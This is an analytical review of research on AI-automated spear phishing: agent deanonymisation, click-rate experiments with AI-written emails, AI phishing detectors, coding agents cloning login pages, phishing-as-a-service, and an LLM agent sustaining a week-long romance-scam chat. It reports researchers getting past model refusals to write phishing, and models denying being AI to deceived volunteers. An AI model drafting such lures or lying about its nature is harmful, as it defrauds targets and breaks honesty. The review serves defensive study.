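An agent's success at identifying people from anonymized interviews depends heavily on how much they have published. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) linked six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published works. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) applied the same method to all 1,250 interviews in the collection, most of them with professionals who were not scientists, and confirmed only 53 identifications, or about 4%. The true number may be higher,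 since the study counted only cases with verifiable evidence. The study also tested defences on those 53 transcripts. After a standard tool removed names and similar identifiers, agents still identified 26 to 40 of the people. When a language model also rewrote the telling details, the number fell to between zero and seven.

In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents a few of a person's film ratings, with some errors added, and had them find that person among 1,000 anonymous rating histories. With only two ratings, GPT-5 found the right history 79% of the time and Claude 4.5 found it 53% of the time, often failing because it left several candidates unresolved. On the open web, an agent based on Google's Gemini worked from 40 old search histories and produced ten identities that the researchers could confirm. The researchers had picked histories that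 repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs or interests, so the result is weak evidence of how often an agent could identify someone from an ordinary history.

Recent models with web access can still settle on the wrong person too early, which spoils the profile. *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of how search agents fail, includes a run in which Kimi K2.6 had to identify someone from a degree in economics, a marriage and some abuse on social media. After its second search, the model treated a short excerpt in the results as conclusive, and its final answer named the wrong person. This single case doesn't show how often such errors happen.

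### What people still supply

An automated system can collect public information and write a profile from it without human help. The systems built by Maroni and by Heiding and colleagues both went from a starting point to a finished profile this way, but people wrote the instructions and supplied access to the models and websites.

People also chose the targets. The agents that Kim and colleagues tested could turn the name of a university into a list of professors, so an attacker doesn't have to name every victim. But a person still decided which universities to search and what kind of employee to look for. Unlike SNAP_R, none of the LLM agents described here had to work out who was worth attacking. That would mean recognizing, for example, that Calder, unlike the orchestra's head of marketing, can approve a payment.

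The other task a person still helps with is resolving doubtful identities. *mimeo* (2026), a legitimate tool, compiles the public work of well-known experts for use by AI agents. It first checks whether a name could refer to several notable people. If so, it asks the user to choose, or stops if no user is present. That decision is supervised under the four degrees. An attacker's system can leave out the question, as Maroni's did, but the step then runs unattended and makes many more mistakes. An attacker interested only in Calder can check in a minute that she is not the marathon runner.

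## Writing the message

Once a system has a profile of the target, it has to write an email that gives the target a reason to click. Two field experiments published in 2026 compared spear phishing emails written by AI with ones written by people, and the results seem to conflict. Heiding and colleagues found that targets clicked equally often whether AI or human experts wrote the emails, while Czybik and colleagues found that targets clicked 2.4 times as often when a human author wrote them. In both experiments, software also built the profiles for the AI emails, so the click rates reflect the quality of the reconnaissance as well as the writing.

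### Four kinds of email for 101 volunteers

Heiding and colleagues assigned their volunteers to four groups at random. The click rates below are shares of emails sent.

| Group | Email | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | One reworded spam email for everybody | 3 of 26 | 12% |
| Human experts | One expert-written email for everybody | 13 of 24 | 54% |
| Fully automated | Written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet for each person | 14 of 26 | 54% |
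| AI with human edits | The same, but people could correct the profile and the text | 14 of 25 | 56% |

The emails also differed in personalisation, which Heiding and colleagues divide into three levels. A mildly personalised email might offer a gift card for a shop that the target never visits. A semi-personalised one fits the target's studies or job, and a hyper-personalised one mentions the target's current projects, particular interests or colleagues. The expert email was semi-personalised, while the AI emails were meant to be hyper-personalised.

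Afterwards the researchers asked the recipients why they had trusted or distrusted the email. About 40% of the answers in each of the two AI groups gave personalisation as a reason for trust, compared with about 20% in the expert group and none in the control group. These shares are rough, because the researchers sorted the answers into categories together instead of independently. But the extra detail did not bring more clicks, probably because the cross-disciplinary project in the expert email suited students and researchers well enough without mentioning their own work. Heiding and colleagues expect the same email to do badly with a more varied audience, but they did not test this.

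### What people changed in the AI's emails

In the group with human edits, two of the researchers read each email before it went out and improved it if they saw a way to make it more credible or relevant. They changed the text of 12 of the 25 emails (48%). Three quarters of these changes were minor, such as replacing a word or two, so they revised only about three emails more substantially.

The groups with and without human edits each produced 14 clicks, and their click rates differ by two percentage points only because one group had an extra member. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that editing helped. It can't rule out an effect either, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from about -24 to +27 points. But a large effect would be surprising, because half of the emails went out unchanged and most of the others differed by a few words.

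After sending the fully automated emails, the researchers also graded them by how much they would have liked to change. They report that 71% of the AI-written emails in this experiment needed no changes, 25% needed small changes of wording and 4% needed some reordering. None needed changes to make them credible or relevant. These percentages fit the 51 emails of both AI groups combined. If the researchers calculated them that way, they saw something to change in 15 emails, 12 of them in the group they were editing. The same tool wrote the emails for both groups, so the editors probably found more to change because editing was their task. Heiding and colleagues suspect that many of the edits were unnecessary.

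They also compare these grades with those of the AI-written emails from their 2023 experiment. Only 25% of those emails needed no changes, and the rest needed work on credibility, relevance or both. The apparent improvement is large, but the 2023 percentages could come from as few as four emails, and the people who graded the later emails had built the tool that wrote them.

### Individually written emails at a German university

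Czybik and colleagues ran their experiment within the regular phishing training at TU Braunschweig and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026. The university had 7,741 employees, and a web search for their email addresses found public information on 4,010 of them. From these 4,010, the team randomly picked 100 people to receive an email a researcher had written for them and 600 to receive generic phishing. The remaining 3,310 got AI-personalised emails. The 3,731 employees without public information could only receive generic phishing.

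The AI emails came from a chain of models small enough to run on a single graphics card. The largest had 14 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. One model extracted information about the person from the first five search results, and another condensed it into a profile. A third picked a suitable sender from the team's list of invented people, and a specially trained version of the same model wrote the email.

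A senior researcher with experience in phishing wrote the human-written emails, using the same kind of information and the same invented senders. The researcher had five minutes to read about each person and two minutes to write. For generic phishing, the team used a password-reset email based on the university's earlier training and a survey invitation it chose from three drafts by GPT-4o.

| Email | Sent | Delivered | Clicks | Share of delivered emails |
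|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by a researcher | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Generic, written by people | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |

Czybik and colleagues report a 10.0% click rate for the AI-personalised emails. This is a share of emails sent, although they say they calculate click rates from emails delivered and do so for the other three. The error makes little difference, because the click rate for the human-written emails is 2.3 times as high by emails delivered and 2.4 times as high by emails sent.

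Among delivered emails, the lead is 14 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 6 to 23, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But one person wrote all 100 human emails, and another expert might have done better or worse.

### Why one experiment found parity and the other a human lead

The two results contradict each other less than they seem to. The experiment with 101 people was too small to rule out a human lead of ten points, which would fit both results. It could not have shown a 2.4-fold lead, because 2.4 times 54% is more than 100%.

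Warnings and recruitment probably explain much of the gap between a 54% click rate for AI emails in one experiment and 10% in the other. A week before the first phishing email, the employees in Braunschweig received a message announcing the training. It linked to material on recognising phishing and told them to delete suspicious emails without clicking, even if they thought an email was part of the exercise. They had not volunteered and could not opt out. The participants in the experiment with the 54% click rate had signed up for a study and expected targeted marketing.

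These conditions applied to everyone in each experiment, whichever email they received, so they can explain why the human-written emails did better only if they hurt the AI emails more. That could happen if wary readers notice awkward phrasing that trusting readers would miss. Neither team tested this.

The studies also differ in the strength of their models, which directly affects the comparison between AI and people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the best models of 2024, whereas the Braunschweig study used small local models. In a trial with a few consenting volunteers, ChatGPT produced better profiles than these local models. Czybik and colleagues treat the researcher's click rate as an upper bound for more advanced models, but this is hard to justify because a model could outdo a person who has two minutes to write.

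The studies also differ in their human baseline. In Braunschweig, the researcher wrote each email for its recipient, whereas Heiding and colleagues compared hyper-personalised AI emails with a single semi-personalised email written by human experts. Those experts might also have outperformed the AI if they had spent time on each recipient.

An earlier experiment offers some evidence that the AI setup affects how well AI-written emails do against human-written ones. *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024) reports a 2023 experiment with students in which human-written emails did much better than GPT-4's, although both were barely personalised. In the next experiment, AI did as well as people, using a newer model, individual profiles and a template containing rules of persuasion. Any of these changes could have closed the gap. The human email may also have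 been weaker the second time, since its click rate fell from at least 69% to 54%.

All these results are consistent with a ranking in which a strong model's emails work about as well as a good email written for a whole group, and a skilled person writing for one recipient does better than a weak model. Nobody has yet compared a strong model with a skilled person writing for one recipient, the comparison that matters most to anyone defending somebody like Ruth Calder.

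### What a deciding experiment would look like

An experiment could settle the question by randomly assigning employees from the same workforce to four groups. The first would receive emails from a small local model, the second emails from the strongest model available, the third a single expert email suited to the whole workforce, and the fourth emails that experts wrote for each person. If the strong model matched the individually written emails, the weakness of the models used in Braunschweig would explain the human lead there. If it matched only the shared email, the parity that Heiding and colleagues found would be due more to their choice of baseline.

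The comparison should include at least half a dozen experts, working from the same profiles and list of senders as the models. The researchers could warn half the recipients in each group about phishing beforehand, to test whether warnings reduce clicks on AI emails more than on human ones. They should also report clicks as a share of emails sent for every group.

Such an experiment would take a lot of work. Each group would need about 290 people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between click rates of 20% and 30%. At seven minutes per email, the individually written ones would take 34 hours. Detecting a difference between 20% and 25% would require nearly 1,100 people in each group and about 127 hours of writing. Variation between the experts would raise these numbers.

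### How much personalisation adds

Czybik and colleagues conclude that AI personalisation almost triples the click rate compared with generic phishing. *AI Goes Phishing*, an announcement from BIFOLD, the research institute of some of the team, initially describes the emails as three times as effective but later gives a click rate 2.4 times as high.

Both figures overstate the effect because they compare different kinds of people. Everyone who received a personalised email had some public information online, while most recipients of generic emails had none. A fairer comparison is with the 600 people who had public information but received generic phishing. Of the 547 generic emails that reached them, 32 led to a click (5.9%), compared with 3.6% among people without public information, who may have clicked less because more of their accounts were inactive. Among people with public information,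 AI personalisation raised the click rate from 5.9% to 10.4%, or about 1.8-fold (95% interval 1.25 to 2.5).

Even this increase may not come entirely from personal details, because the topic and supposed sender changed too. The personalised emails were mostly conference invitations, requests to collaborate and similar academic messages, whereas the generic ones were about a password and a survey. Click rates also vary among generic emails. Two password emails in the university's 2024 training drew clicks from 5.3% of scientific staff and 7.0% of other staff, both higher than the rates for the generic emails in the experiment.

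The experiment with 101 people has the same weakness, as its control email was reworded spam about a workshop that charged a fee. It is unclear how much of the gap between the control email's 12% and the AI emails' 54% was due to personalisation, particularly as the expert email also reached 54% with little more than a name and a suitable topic.

### Why people with the richest profiles clicked least

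Czybik and colleagues divided the people with public information into three groups by the length of their AI-written profiles. Emails based on longer profiles were clicked less often, although one would expect them to be more convincing. The table shows clicks as shares of delivered emails, and its last column combines the two generic emails.

| Profile | AI-personalised email | Generic email |
|---|---|---|
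| Short | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) |
| Medium | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) |
| Long | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) |

Personalised emails drew only half as many clicks from people with long profiles as from the others, and hardly more than generic emails did. Czybik and colleagues argue that this happens because models repeat the facts when they have only a few, which makes the email short and concrete, but paraphrase when they have a lot of information, which leaves fewer recognisable details in the email.

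They support this explanation with measurements of word overlap. They compared each profile with the web text behind it, using a score that runs from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (the same words in the same proportions). At the 60th percentile, the score was 0.40 for short profiles, 0.28 for medium ones and 0.20 for long ones. They also calculated the share of each profile's words that reappeared in the email. The median was 18% for short and medium profiles and 17% for long ones.

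Their third measurement compares the 15 most frequent words of the profile with the 15 most frequent words of the email, leaving out words such as "the". It divides the number of shared words by the number of different words in the two lists together. If the lists share *k* words, the score is

*k* / (30 − *k*),

so a score of 0.1 or less means that they share at most two. This was the case for 65% of the emails based on short profiles, 62% of those based on medium profiles and 70% of those based on long ones.

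These measurements show that little of the profile reached the email in any group, but they do not explain well why clicks fell by half. The difference between 18% and 17% is tiny, and the longer profiles contributed more words, since 17% of 800 words is 136 and 18% of 400 is 72. The scores for the most frequent words differ by a few percentage points, and the medium profiles scored best without drawing the most clicks. Only the comparison with the web text shows a large difference, and it concerns how the models wrote the profiles, a step before the email. To protect the employees, the team analysed clicks only in aggregate, and it did not report whether the emails that kept more details drew more clicks.

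One other possible explanation is that people with long profiles are more careful with email in general. They clicked on the generic emails as often as people with short profiles did, which is evidence against this. But each of those click rates is based on ten clicks, so a moderate difference in caution could have gone unnoticed.

People with long profiles might also be tired of conference invitations and offers to collaborate. Most of them are presumably established academics, who receive plenty of these emails, many of them dubious. They may ignore another invitation, however well written, and still react to a password reset like everybody else. The human-written emails had similar topics and could help test this idea, but Czybik and colleagues do not break down their 24 clicks by profile length.

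Errors in the profiles could also matter. The team measured how long each model-written profile was, not how much true information it contained. A profile can grow long because the model merged two people with similar names, which Czybik and colleagues say did occur, or because it made things up. The low similarity between long profiles and their sources would fit such errors. If Calder's profile is long because it includes the marathon runner's races, the extra length makes the email worse.

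Finally, personalisation may have worked about equally well in all three groups. It roughly doubled the click rate for people with short and medium profiles and raised it by a factor of 1.2 for people with long ones. If the true effect were the same in all three groups, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 15% of the time. It is therefore unclear why people with long profiles had a low click rate on personalised emails, although the low rate itself is well established.

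### Accurate details and invented ones

A survey in *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly how people respond when the details are right. It asked 180 working adults in the United States for their name, employer, job title and responsibilities, and for the first name of a coworker and a project they shared. GPT-4o then wrote eight phishing emails for each participant, two at each of four levels of detail. The participants rated how convincing each email was and said whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

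| Details given to the model | Convincingness (0–100) | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Also responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also coworker and shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

The percentages measure what participants said they would do. Participants knew that every email was simulated phishing, and no real link was involved, so the figures are weak evidence of how many people would click at work. The comparison between levels of detail is more useful. Only the highest level differed clearly from the lowest in the share of people who said they would open the link. Among responses other than opening the link, reporting the email fell from 37% at the lowest level to 28% at the highest, which would leave a security team with fewer warnings.

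Personal details made an email more convincing when they fitted the recipient's work. Participants mentioned personalisation or relevance 329 times in their explanations, a third of the time as something that made the email less convincing. One participant did not write lesson plans and so rejected an email about them. Others thought a real request of that kind would have come by phone or company chat.

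The results for the highest level also suggest that how an email uses a detail matters more than whether the detail is present. Of the 358 emails at that level, 300 came from a supposed sender who was named and mentioned the participant's coworker. Participants would have opened 47.3% of these 300 emails. The published percentages imply that they would have opened 12 of the other 58, or 21%, which is less than at the lowest level. GPT-4o had the same information in both cases. Francia and colleagues classified the senders after the survey and had not assigned them at random, so other features of the emails may explain the difference.

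The apparent conflict between this survey and the Braunschweig finding that richer profiles drew fewer clicks may come from differences in the personal information and how it was used. The survey participants supplied the details themselves, including facts that no web search would find, and the researchers instructed GPT-4o to use them. In Braunschweig, the information came from web pages of uneven quality, and most of it never reached the email.

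Models also make up many of the details in their emails. Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, had five models write nearly 18,000 emails based on the public posts of 200 Instagram users. On average, a user's posts contained eight or nine names of people, places, organisations and the like, but the emails contained 17 to 50, most of them invented. Only one or two details specific to the user, such as a hobby or a recent trip, carried over from the posts.

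These emails still did very well in the tests. Other language models judged 87% to 98% of each model's emails relevant to the user, but a single correct detail was enough for an email to count as relevant. In a separate test, 70 people recruited online rated how suspicious emails looked, from 1 to 5. The AI-written phishing emails averaged 2.75 and real phishing emails 4.44. The raters who saw the AI emails found ordinary business emails slightly more suspicious, at 3.11.

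The test favoured the AI emails in two ways. The real phishing emails came from a database of reported phishing, so somebody had already recognised them or emails like them. The raters were also strangers to the Instagram users, so an invented friend or festival looked as plausible to them as a real one. The users themselves would have noticed the invention, and the survey by Francia and colleagues suggests that it would have made them suspicious. For ethical reasons, Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues never sent the emails to the users, and they describe their result as a measure of how plausible the emails look to a neutral reader.

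Ratings by strangers are a poor substitute for click rates when measuring how well personalisation works, because strangers can't tell whether the personal details are true. An email to Calder that mentions her orchestra's "spring gala committee" would look well researched to an outside rater, but Calder would know at once that no such committee exists.

None of the click experiments described here used a model released in 2026. In the most recent, *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025), 108 older volunteers received 268 AI-written emails, and 12 of the volunteers clicked. The experiment used templates and had no human baseline. Stronger models probably make fewer mistakes with long profiles and invent less, which would narrow the human lead that Czybik and colleagues found. BIFOLD also expects click rates to be higher with more powerful models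 and among people who have not been warned.

### The degree of automation reached

Writing was unattended in Heiding and colleagues' fully automated group, where nobody read the emails before the tool sent them, and supervised in the group where people edited them. Some models refused when openly asked for phishing emails, but this did not stop the researchers.

By the same standard, the writing in Braunschweig was supervised. The BIFOLD announcement says that language models can research a person and compose the email "entirely without human involvement", but the team read all the emails in its experiment to exclude offensive or harmful content, and removed four. An attacker could skip this check, and because the team removed so few emails, the click rates would have been practically the same without it.

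In both experiments, people wrote the instructions and chose the models. Czybik and colleagues also invented the senders, and to choose the best model they had ten volunteers rate sample emails without knowing which model had written them. They automated one part of the set-up by using GPT-4o to produce the fictional profiles and emails on which they trained their writing model. Neither team had a system develop and test its own instructions.

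## Sending the message and preparing what stands behind it

Once the email to Ruth Calder is written, it has to reach her inbox, and any link in it has to lead somewhere. Both require accounts, domains and servers that somebody must obtain beforehand. The field experiments on AI phishing provide little evidence about this step, because people prepared nearly everything and, in the largest experiment, the emails bypassed the spam filter. Many criminals don't automate the step because they can rent what they need.

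### What delivery requires

The attacker needs a sender identity, meaning a name, an email address and usually a job that gives the supposed sender a reason to write. The attacker also has to register or take over the address's domain, the part after the @ sign. A mail server passes the message to the orchestra's mail system. The page behind a link needs its own domain and server.

The receiving system examines the sender as well as the text. It can check whether the server is authorised to send mail for the domain in the address, and what reputation that domain has, based on what it has sent before and how recipients reacted. A newly registered domain has no such record. The system can also compare messages, which matters because 300 emails from an unknown researcher to people at the same organisation are abnormal even though one would not be.

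A language model can vary the text for every recipient, but this doesn't improve the sending domain's reputation. In its description of a 2026 phishing campaign, Microsoft says its email filter relies on signs of a coordinated campaign and the sender's behaviour as well as the content of the message. Microsoft also describes an alert that triggers when someone follows a link from a rarely seen sender and then signs in by an unusual route, so an attack can still be detected after its email gets past the filter. This is Microsoft's account of its own product and doesn't measure how well it works.

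### What the experiments left out

In Braunschweig, the emails came from a server that hosted the university's commercial phishing training platform, and the university exempted this server from its spam filter. Czybik and colleagues also prepared the domains for their invented senders, in five categories including conference invitations and international exchange.

Even with the exemption, delivery reports confirmed the arrival of only 89.5% of the emails. Dead addresses probably explain some of the missing confirmations, but not all. The reports confirmed delivery of 88.6% of the generic password emails and 80.1% of the generic survey invitations, although the researchers had assigned people to the two emails at random. With more than 2,000 people in each group, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. Either something blocked some of the survey emails despite the exemption, or the delivery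 reports were incomplete. The 89.5% is therefore a poor estimate of how many emails would arrive from an attacker's server.

Heiding and colleagues built their own sending tool, which puts their set-up closer to an attacker's. But they calculated click rates as a share of all emails sent, so an email blocked by a filter would count the same as one the recipient ignored. A few dozen messages to volunteers also don't show how filters would respond to thousands from the same source.

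When participants explained why an email had seemed suspicious, they named the sender more often than anything else. Heiding and colleagues consider this unsurprising, because the emails came from a custom domain rather than the supposed sender's institution. An attacker who controlled a real colleague's account would not have this problem, but would first have to break into the account. The click rates in the experiment therefore apply to emails from an unfamiliar address, and might be higher for a familiar one.

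### One email and a whole campaign

Czybik and colleagues report that the university's commercial spam filter and threat management system flagged only 1 of their 3,949 attack emails. They attribute this to the emails' resemblance to ordinary human writing. The result is strong evidence that the wording alone did not trigger detection, but weaker evidence that such emails would get through from an unknown source, particularly if the test emails came from the server the university already used for its training.

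Another weakness of the emails was that each invented sender wrote to many people. Czybik and colleagues acknowledge that the senders' names could have been a reliable signal for filtering. Although the text differed for each recipient, anyone who recognised one email as phishing could have searched for the others by the sender's name.

Suppose each recipient has a 1% chance of reporting the email. The first report then comes, on average, from the hundredth recipient. If a sender writes to 300 people, the chance that nobody reports it is

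0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

A single report can thus protect many colleagues, provided the security team acts before they open their copies.

Blocking adds little to the cost of phishing. Filters reject mail from overused domains, so attackers have to keep buying new ones. Heiding and colleagues estimate that this costs about one cent per email, and running the models cost them another four cents. If faster blocking meant each domain could send only a tenth as many emails, the total would rise from five cents to 14, still far less than the cost of half an hour of a person's work.

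### Language models as detectors

Heiding and colleagues also tested whether language models could recognise phishing. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o the sender's address, subject and text of 381 emails and asked how likely each was to be suspicious. They counted an email as flagged if the model put that likelihood above 50%.

| Emails | Number | Flagged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Flagged by GPT-4o |
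|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 18 | 0% | 11% |
| AI-written, for the participants | 51 | 100% | 15% |
| AI-written, for invented people | 250 | 100% | 18% |
| Written by human experts | 9 | 100% | 55% |
| Ordinary phishing | 53 | 81% | 69% |

Claude flagged 97.25% of the 363 malicious emails, and the ten it missed were all ordinary phishing. GPT-4o flagged only about a quarter of the 363. Both models were current in 2024, so whether AI could detect AI phishing depended heavily on the model.

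The tool wrote 301 of the 363 malicious emails from the same instruction template, so the 97.25% also partly measures how well Claude recognised emails from that template. Claude often cited the sender's address in its explanations, as the human participants did, so it might have done worse on the same text from a trusted account.

The bigger gap in the evidence concerns false alarms. Claude flagged none of the 18 legitimate emails, but the 95% Wilson interval for its false-alarm rate runs from zero to 17.6%. In a real inbox, where most mail is legitimate, even a low rate causes trouble. If a share *b* of all emails is phishing, and a detector flags a share *d* of the phishing and a share *f* of the legitimate mail, then the share of its alerts that are correct is

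*db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Suppose one email in a thousand is phishing and the detector catches 97.25% of it. Only 9% of its alerts would be correct if the false-alarm rate were 1%, and about half if it were 0.1%. A test would need around 3,800 legitimate emails with no false alarms to show that the rate is below 0.1%. Heiding and colleagues recognise that their dataset does not support claims about general email filtering, and recommend tests on more balanced datasets. A realistic test would go further and use an organisation's actual mail, in which phishing is rare and legitimate requests for payment or passwords are common.

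Detection also depends on how the question is worded. In a smaller test with 20 emails, five of them legitimate, models recognised more phishing when asked whether an email was suspicious than when asked what its intention was. But asking about suspicion also led Mistral's model to flag many legitimate emails. Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle, since Heiding and colleagues put it at $3 to $9 per thousand emails.

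Results from other detectors also vary. Heiding and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Opara and others in which phishing written by GPT-4o got past the filters of major email providers, while a detector based on writing style was 96% accurate. Neither result shows how well a given organisation's defences would work.

### Building the page behind the link

A link in a phishing email often leads to a copy of a familiar login page. In *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents*, Malloy and Tegawende (2026) tested whether coding agents can build such a copy for someone who cannot program. They gave 40 models a picture of a real website and five differently worded requests to recreate it. The agents could create files and run commands without asking for approval.

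The published results list 37 of the models. Of these, 21 produced at least one site that ran without errors, and nine produced a working site on all five attempts. Of the 185 attempts, 82 (44%) succeeded. Models from the Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok families succeeded in 76 of 100 attempts, and the other models in six of 85.

Many of the failures had little to do with web design. Some models described what to do or wrote the code into the chat window instead of creating files, so the researchers gave them small additional instructions. Some sites needed only minor corrections to run, but the researchers left them unfixed because their imagined user has no technical skills. An attacker who can program would have got more working sites from the same models.

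According to the results, only Claude Opus 4.5 and Mistral Medium 3 refused, but the description of the method says that no model did. The requests did not reveal a criminal purpose, so these figures do not show how often the models would refuse an explicit request for a phishing site.

A site that runs may still look nothing like the original. Malloy and Tegawende compared screenshots pixel by pixel and rescaled the scores so that the closest copy got 100% and the least similar got 0%. GPT-5 and two of OpenAI's coding models scored between 92% and 100%, a third coding model scored 54%, and no other model exceeded 31%. GPT-5-Codex scored highest but produced a working site in only two of its five attempts. The scores rank the copies but do not measure whether any would fool a visitor, who might notice a wrong logo but would hardly notice a shifted button.

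The researchers ran the sites only on their own computer, without domains, and didn't show them to test subjects. The experiment is good evidence that the better coding agents of early 2026 could build a web page from a picture, and newer ones can probably do it more reliably. It didn't test keeping the page online once browsers and hosting companies start to block it.

### Renting the step

Before LLM agents existed, criminals could already avoid most of this work through phishing as a service, in which a group builds and maintains the infrastructure and rents it to others. Microsoft (2025) describes one such service, RaccoonO365, which sold phishing kits by subscription until the company seized 338 of its websites in September 2025. According to Microsoft, subscribers received email texts and imitation Microsoft login pages, and could enter up to 9,000 target addresses a day. Another service,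 Tycoon 2FA, had been active since at least 2023. According to Microsoft's *How a global coalition disrupted Tycoon* (2026), it was responsible for tens of millions of fraudulent emails a month, which reached more than 500,000 organisations.

EvilTokens, which launched in February 2026, added AI to this business model. Greig (2026), in *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals*, reports that customers paid $1,500 to join and $500 a month. They got dozens of ready-made email templates and web pages, an AI assistant for adapting emails to a target, and customer support. *EvilTokens*, an analysis by the security company mnemonic, adds that the package included tools for sending emails. Other AI features helped customers exploit the mailboxes they had broken into.

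The service also reduced the need for a convincing fake login page. Its most popular method tricked victims into approving the attacker's access on Microsoft's genuine sign-in site. Microsoft linked EvilTokens to more than 12,000 compromised inboxes at over 10,000 organisations. These figures are evidence that rented infrastructure works at scale, but they don't show how much of the effect was due to AI-written emails and how much to the sign-in method.

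SC Media's *EvilTokens phishing service scales attacks 1,380% with AI integration* (2026) attributes a nearly fifteenfold increase over the previous year largely to AI, but the figure presumably describes a broader category of attacks, because EvilTokens only started in February 2026. SC Media also gives different prices, from $600 to $1,500, which may refer to other subscription tiers or an earlier date.

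At the prices Greig reports, the first year of EvilTokens costs $7,500. Hiring a programmer for the 260 hours that Heiding and colleagues spent on their tool would cost more than that unless the programmer charged less than $29 an hour. The researchers' tool profiled each target, while EvilTokens supplied the infrastructure, so the two aren't equivalent. Still, a criminal who wants to reach Calder has little reason to develop an agent that can set up servers when a subscription includes them.

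Renting also reduces the human work needed per campaign, even if no AI agent has taken that work over. The customer does hardly any of the set-up because the operators and their support staff do it for all customers together.

### The degree of automation reached

Sending needs no people once the accounts and servers exist, as was already true of SNAP_R in 2016. Some coding agents also built a web page without extra instructions, but people chose the site to copy, wrote the requests and started the resulting site.

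Attackers have also automated part of the server set-up. In the campaign that Microsoft associates with EvilTokens, they used a cloud platform to create thousands of short-lived servers automatically. Microsoft's *Unmasking EvilTokens* (2026) lists automated infrastructure among the service's features. Conventional scripts can do this too, so the automation alone is not evidence that an AI agent was making the decisions.

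People still supplied the domains in both field experiments. Neither these experiments nor the test of coding agents required a model to pay for a domain, open an account with a provider that checks identities, or find a replacement after a provider had blocked it, so they do not show whether a model could do these tasks. An agent with a browser and a means of payment could plausibly buy a domain, since this is an ordinary online purchase. Identity checks would probably be harder because they may require a document or phone number that belongs to a real person, and a criminal might supply a stolen one during set-up.

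Some blocked infrastructure is easier to replace than others. Software can start a new server when one disappears, but diagnosing an unexpected block and finding a way to continue would require an agent to repair its own failures. Recovering from a takedown is harder still. In September 2026, Microsoft and its partners seized 50 EvilTokens websites and disabled another 150 domains, and British police arrested two alleged operators. Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) argues that disrupting one service forces the market to adapt. Customers may only need to subscribe to a competitor, but somebody has to rebuild the service or start a new one.

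## Keeping up a conversation with the target

Ruth Calder may reply to the email instead of clicking the link or deleting it. She may ask who the sender is, or why the invoice didn't come through the architect. Until then, the attacker needed only one message that seemed genuine for the half minute she spent reading it. Once she replies, the attacker has to keep up a correspondence, which is harder for an automated system.

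The system has to keep track of what both sides have written, even if Calder takes four days to answer. It also has to keep its story consistent. An invented detail causes no problems in a single email, but later messages have to match it. If the system poses as a consultant and mentions an office in Leeds on Monday, it can't say on Thursday that the office is in Bristol. If Calder raises doubts about something that no public page covers, the system must invent an answer, change the subject or give up. It also has to choose when to make its request. Asking for payment in the second message looks like fraud, but if the request comes too late, she may have lost interest. Long conversations also leave more room for mistakes, although people forgive many of them.

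### A week of texting with a person and an agent

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment on long conversations, reported in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (USENIX Security 2026). They studied romance baiting, a fraud in which a stranger befriends or courts someone by text message for weeks and then steers them towards a fake investment. They interviewed people from inside the scam business and simulated the friendship phase with volunteers from a university community and its networks.

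The volunteers had signed up for a study of how people form relationships online. For seven days, each texted with two partners on WhatsApp, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each conversation. They believed that both partners were people, but one was an LLM agent. Both partners had an invented identity and followed a seven-day agenda that moved from small talk to more personal subjects and was based on scammers' handbooks and victims' chats. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, as a stand-in for the fraudulent investment platform. Twenty-two people from 12 countries completed the week and filled in questionnaires about how much they trusted each partner. They learned only afterwards that one partner was an AI.

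Participants trusted the agent more than the human partner. If people trusted both equally, a gap in overall trust scores at least this large would occur in fewer than one in a hundred such experiments (*p* = 0.007). The agent also scored higher on emotional trust (*p* = 0.004) and on the feeling of connection during conversations (*p* = 0.020). It scored higher on reliability (*p* = 0.076) and trust in online communication (*p* = 0.085) too, but these gaps could more easily be due to chance. When asked to install the app, 46% did so for the agent and 18% for the human partner.

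The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the conversation and GPT-4o mainly for summaries. An ordinary chatbot answers instantly, never writes first and doesn't track the passing of days, so the researchers added software to compensate. The agent kept summaries of earlier days along with the latest messages. After a long silence, it could write first if a model judged that the volunteer would welcome a message. It also timed its replies to resemble a busy person's.

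The agent sometimes forgot a volunteer's name or introduced itself a second time, but volunteers accepted its apology for being forgetful. Some volunteers briefly suspected that their partner was an AI, usually because it knew so much, but nearly all of them decided it was human. One asked directly and believed the denial. In a separate test, Gressel and colleagues asked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five versions of this question, 20 times each. The 300 answers included no admission of being an AI.

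Once the volunteers knew that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. Hindsight probably explains part of the result, but if the volunteers had noticed no difference, only about 11 would have guessed correctly. They must have noticed something different about the agent, perhaps its constant attention, without concluding that it was an AI. People who know beforehand that they may be talking to a machine might recognize it more often, but the experiment did not test this.

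### How well the results hold up

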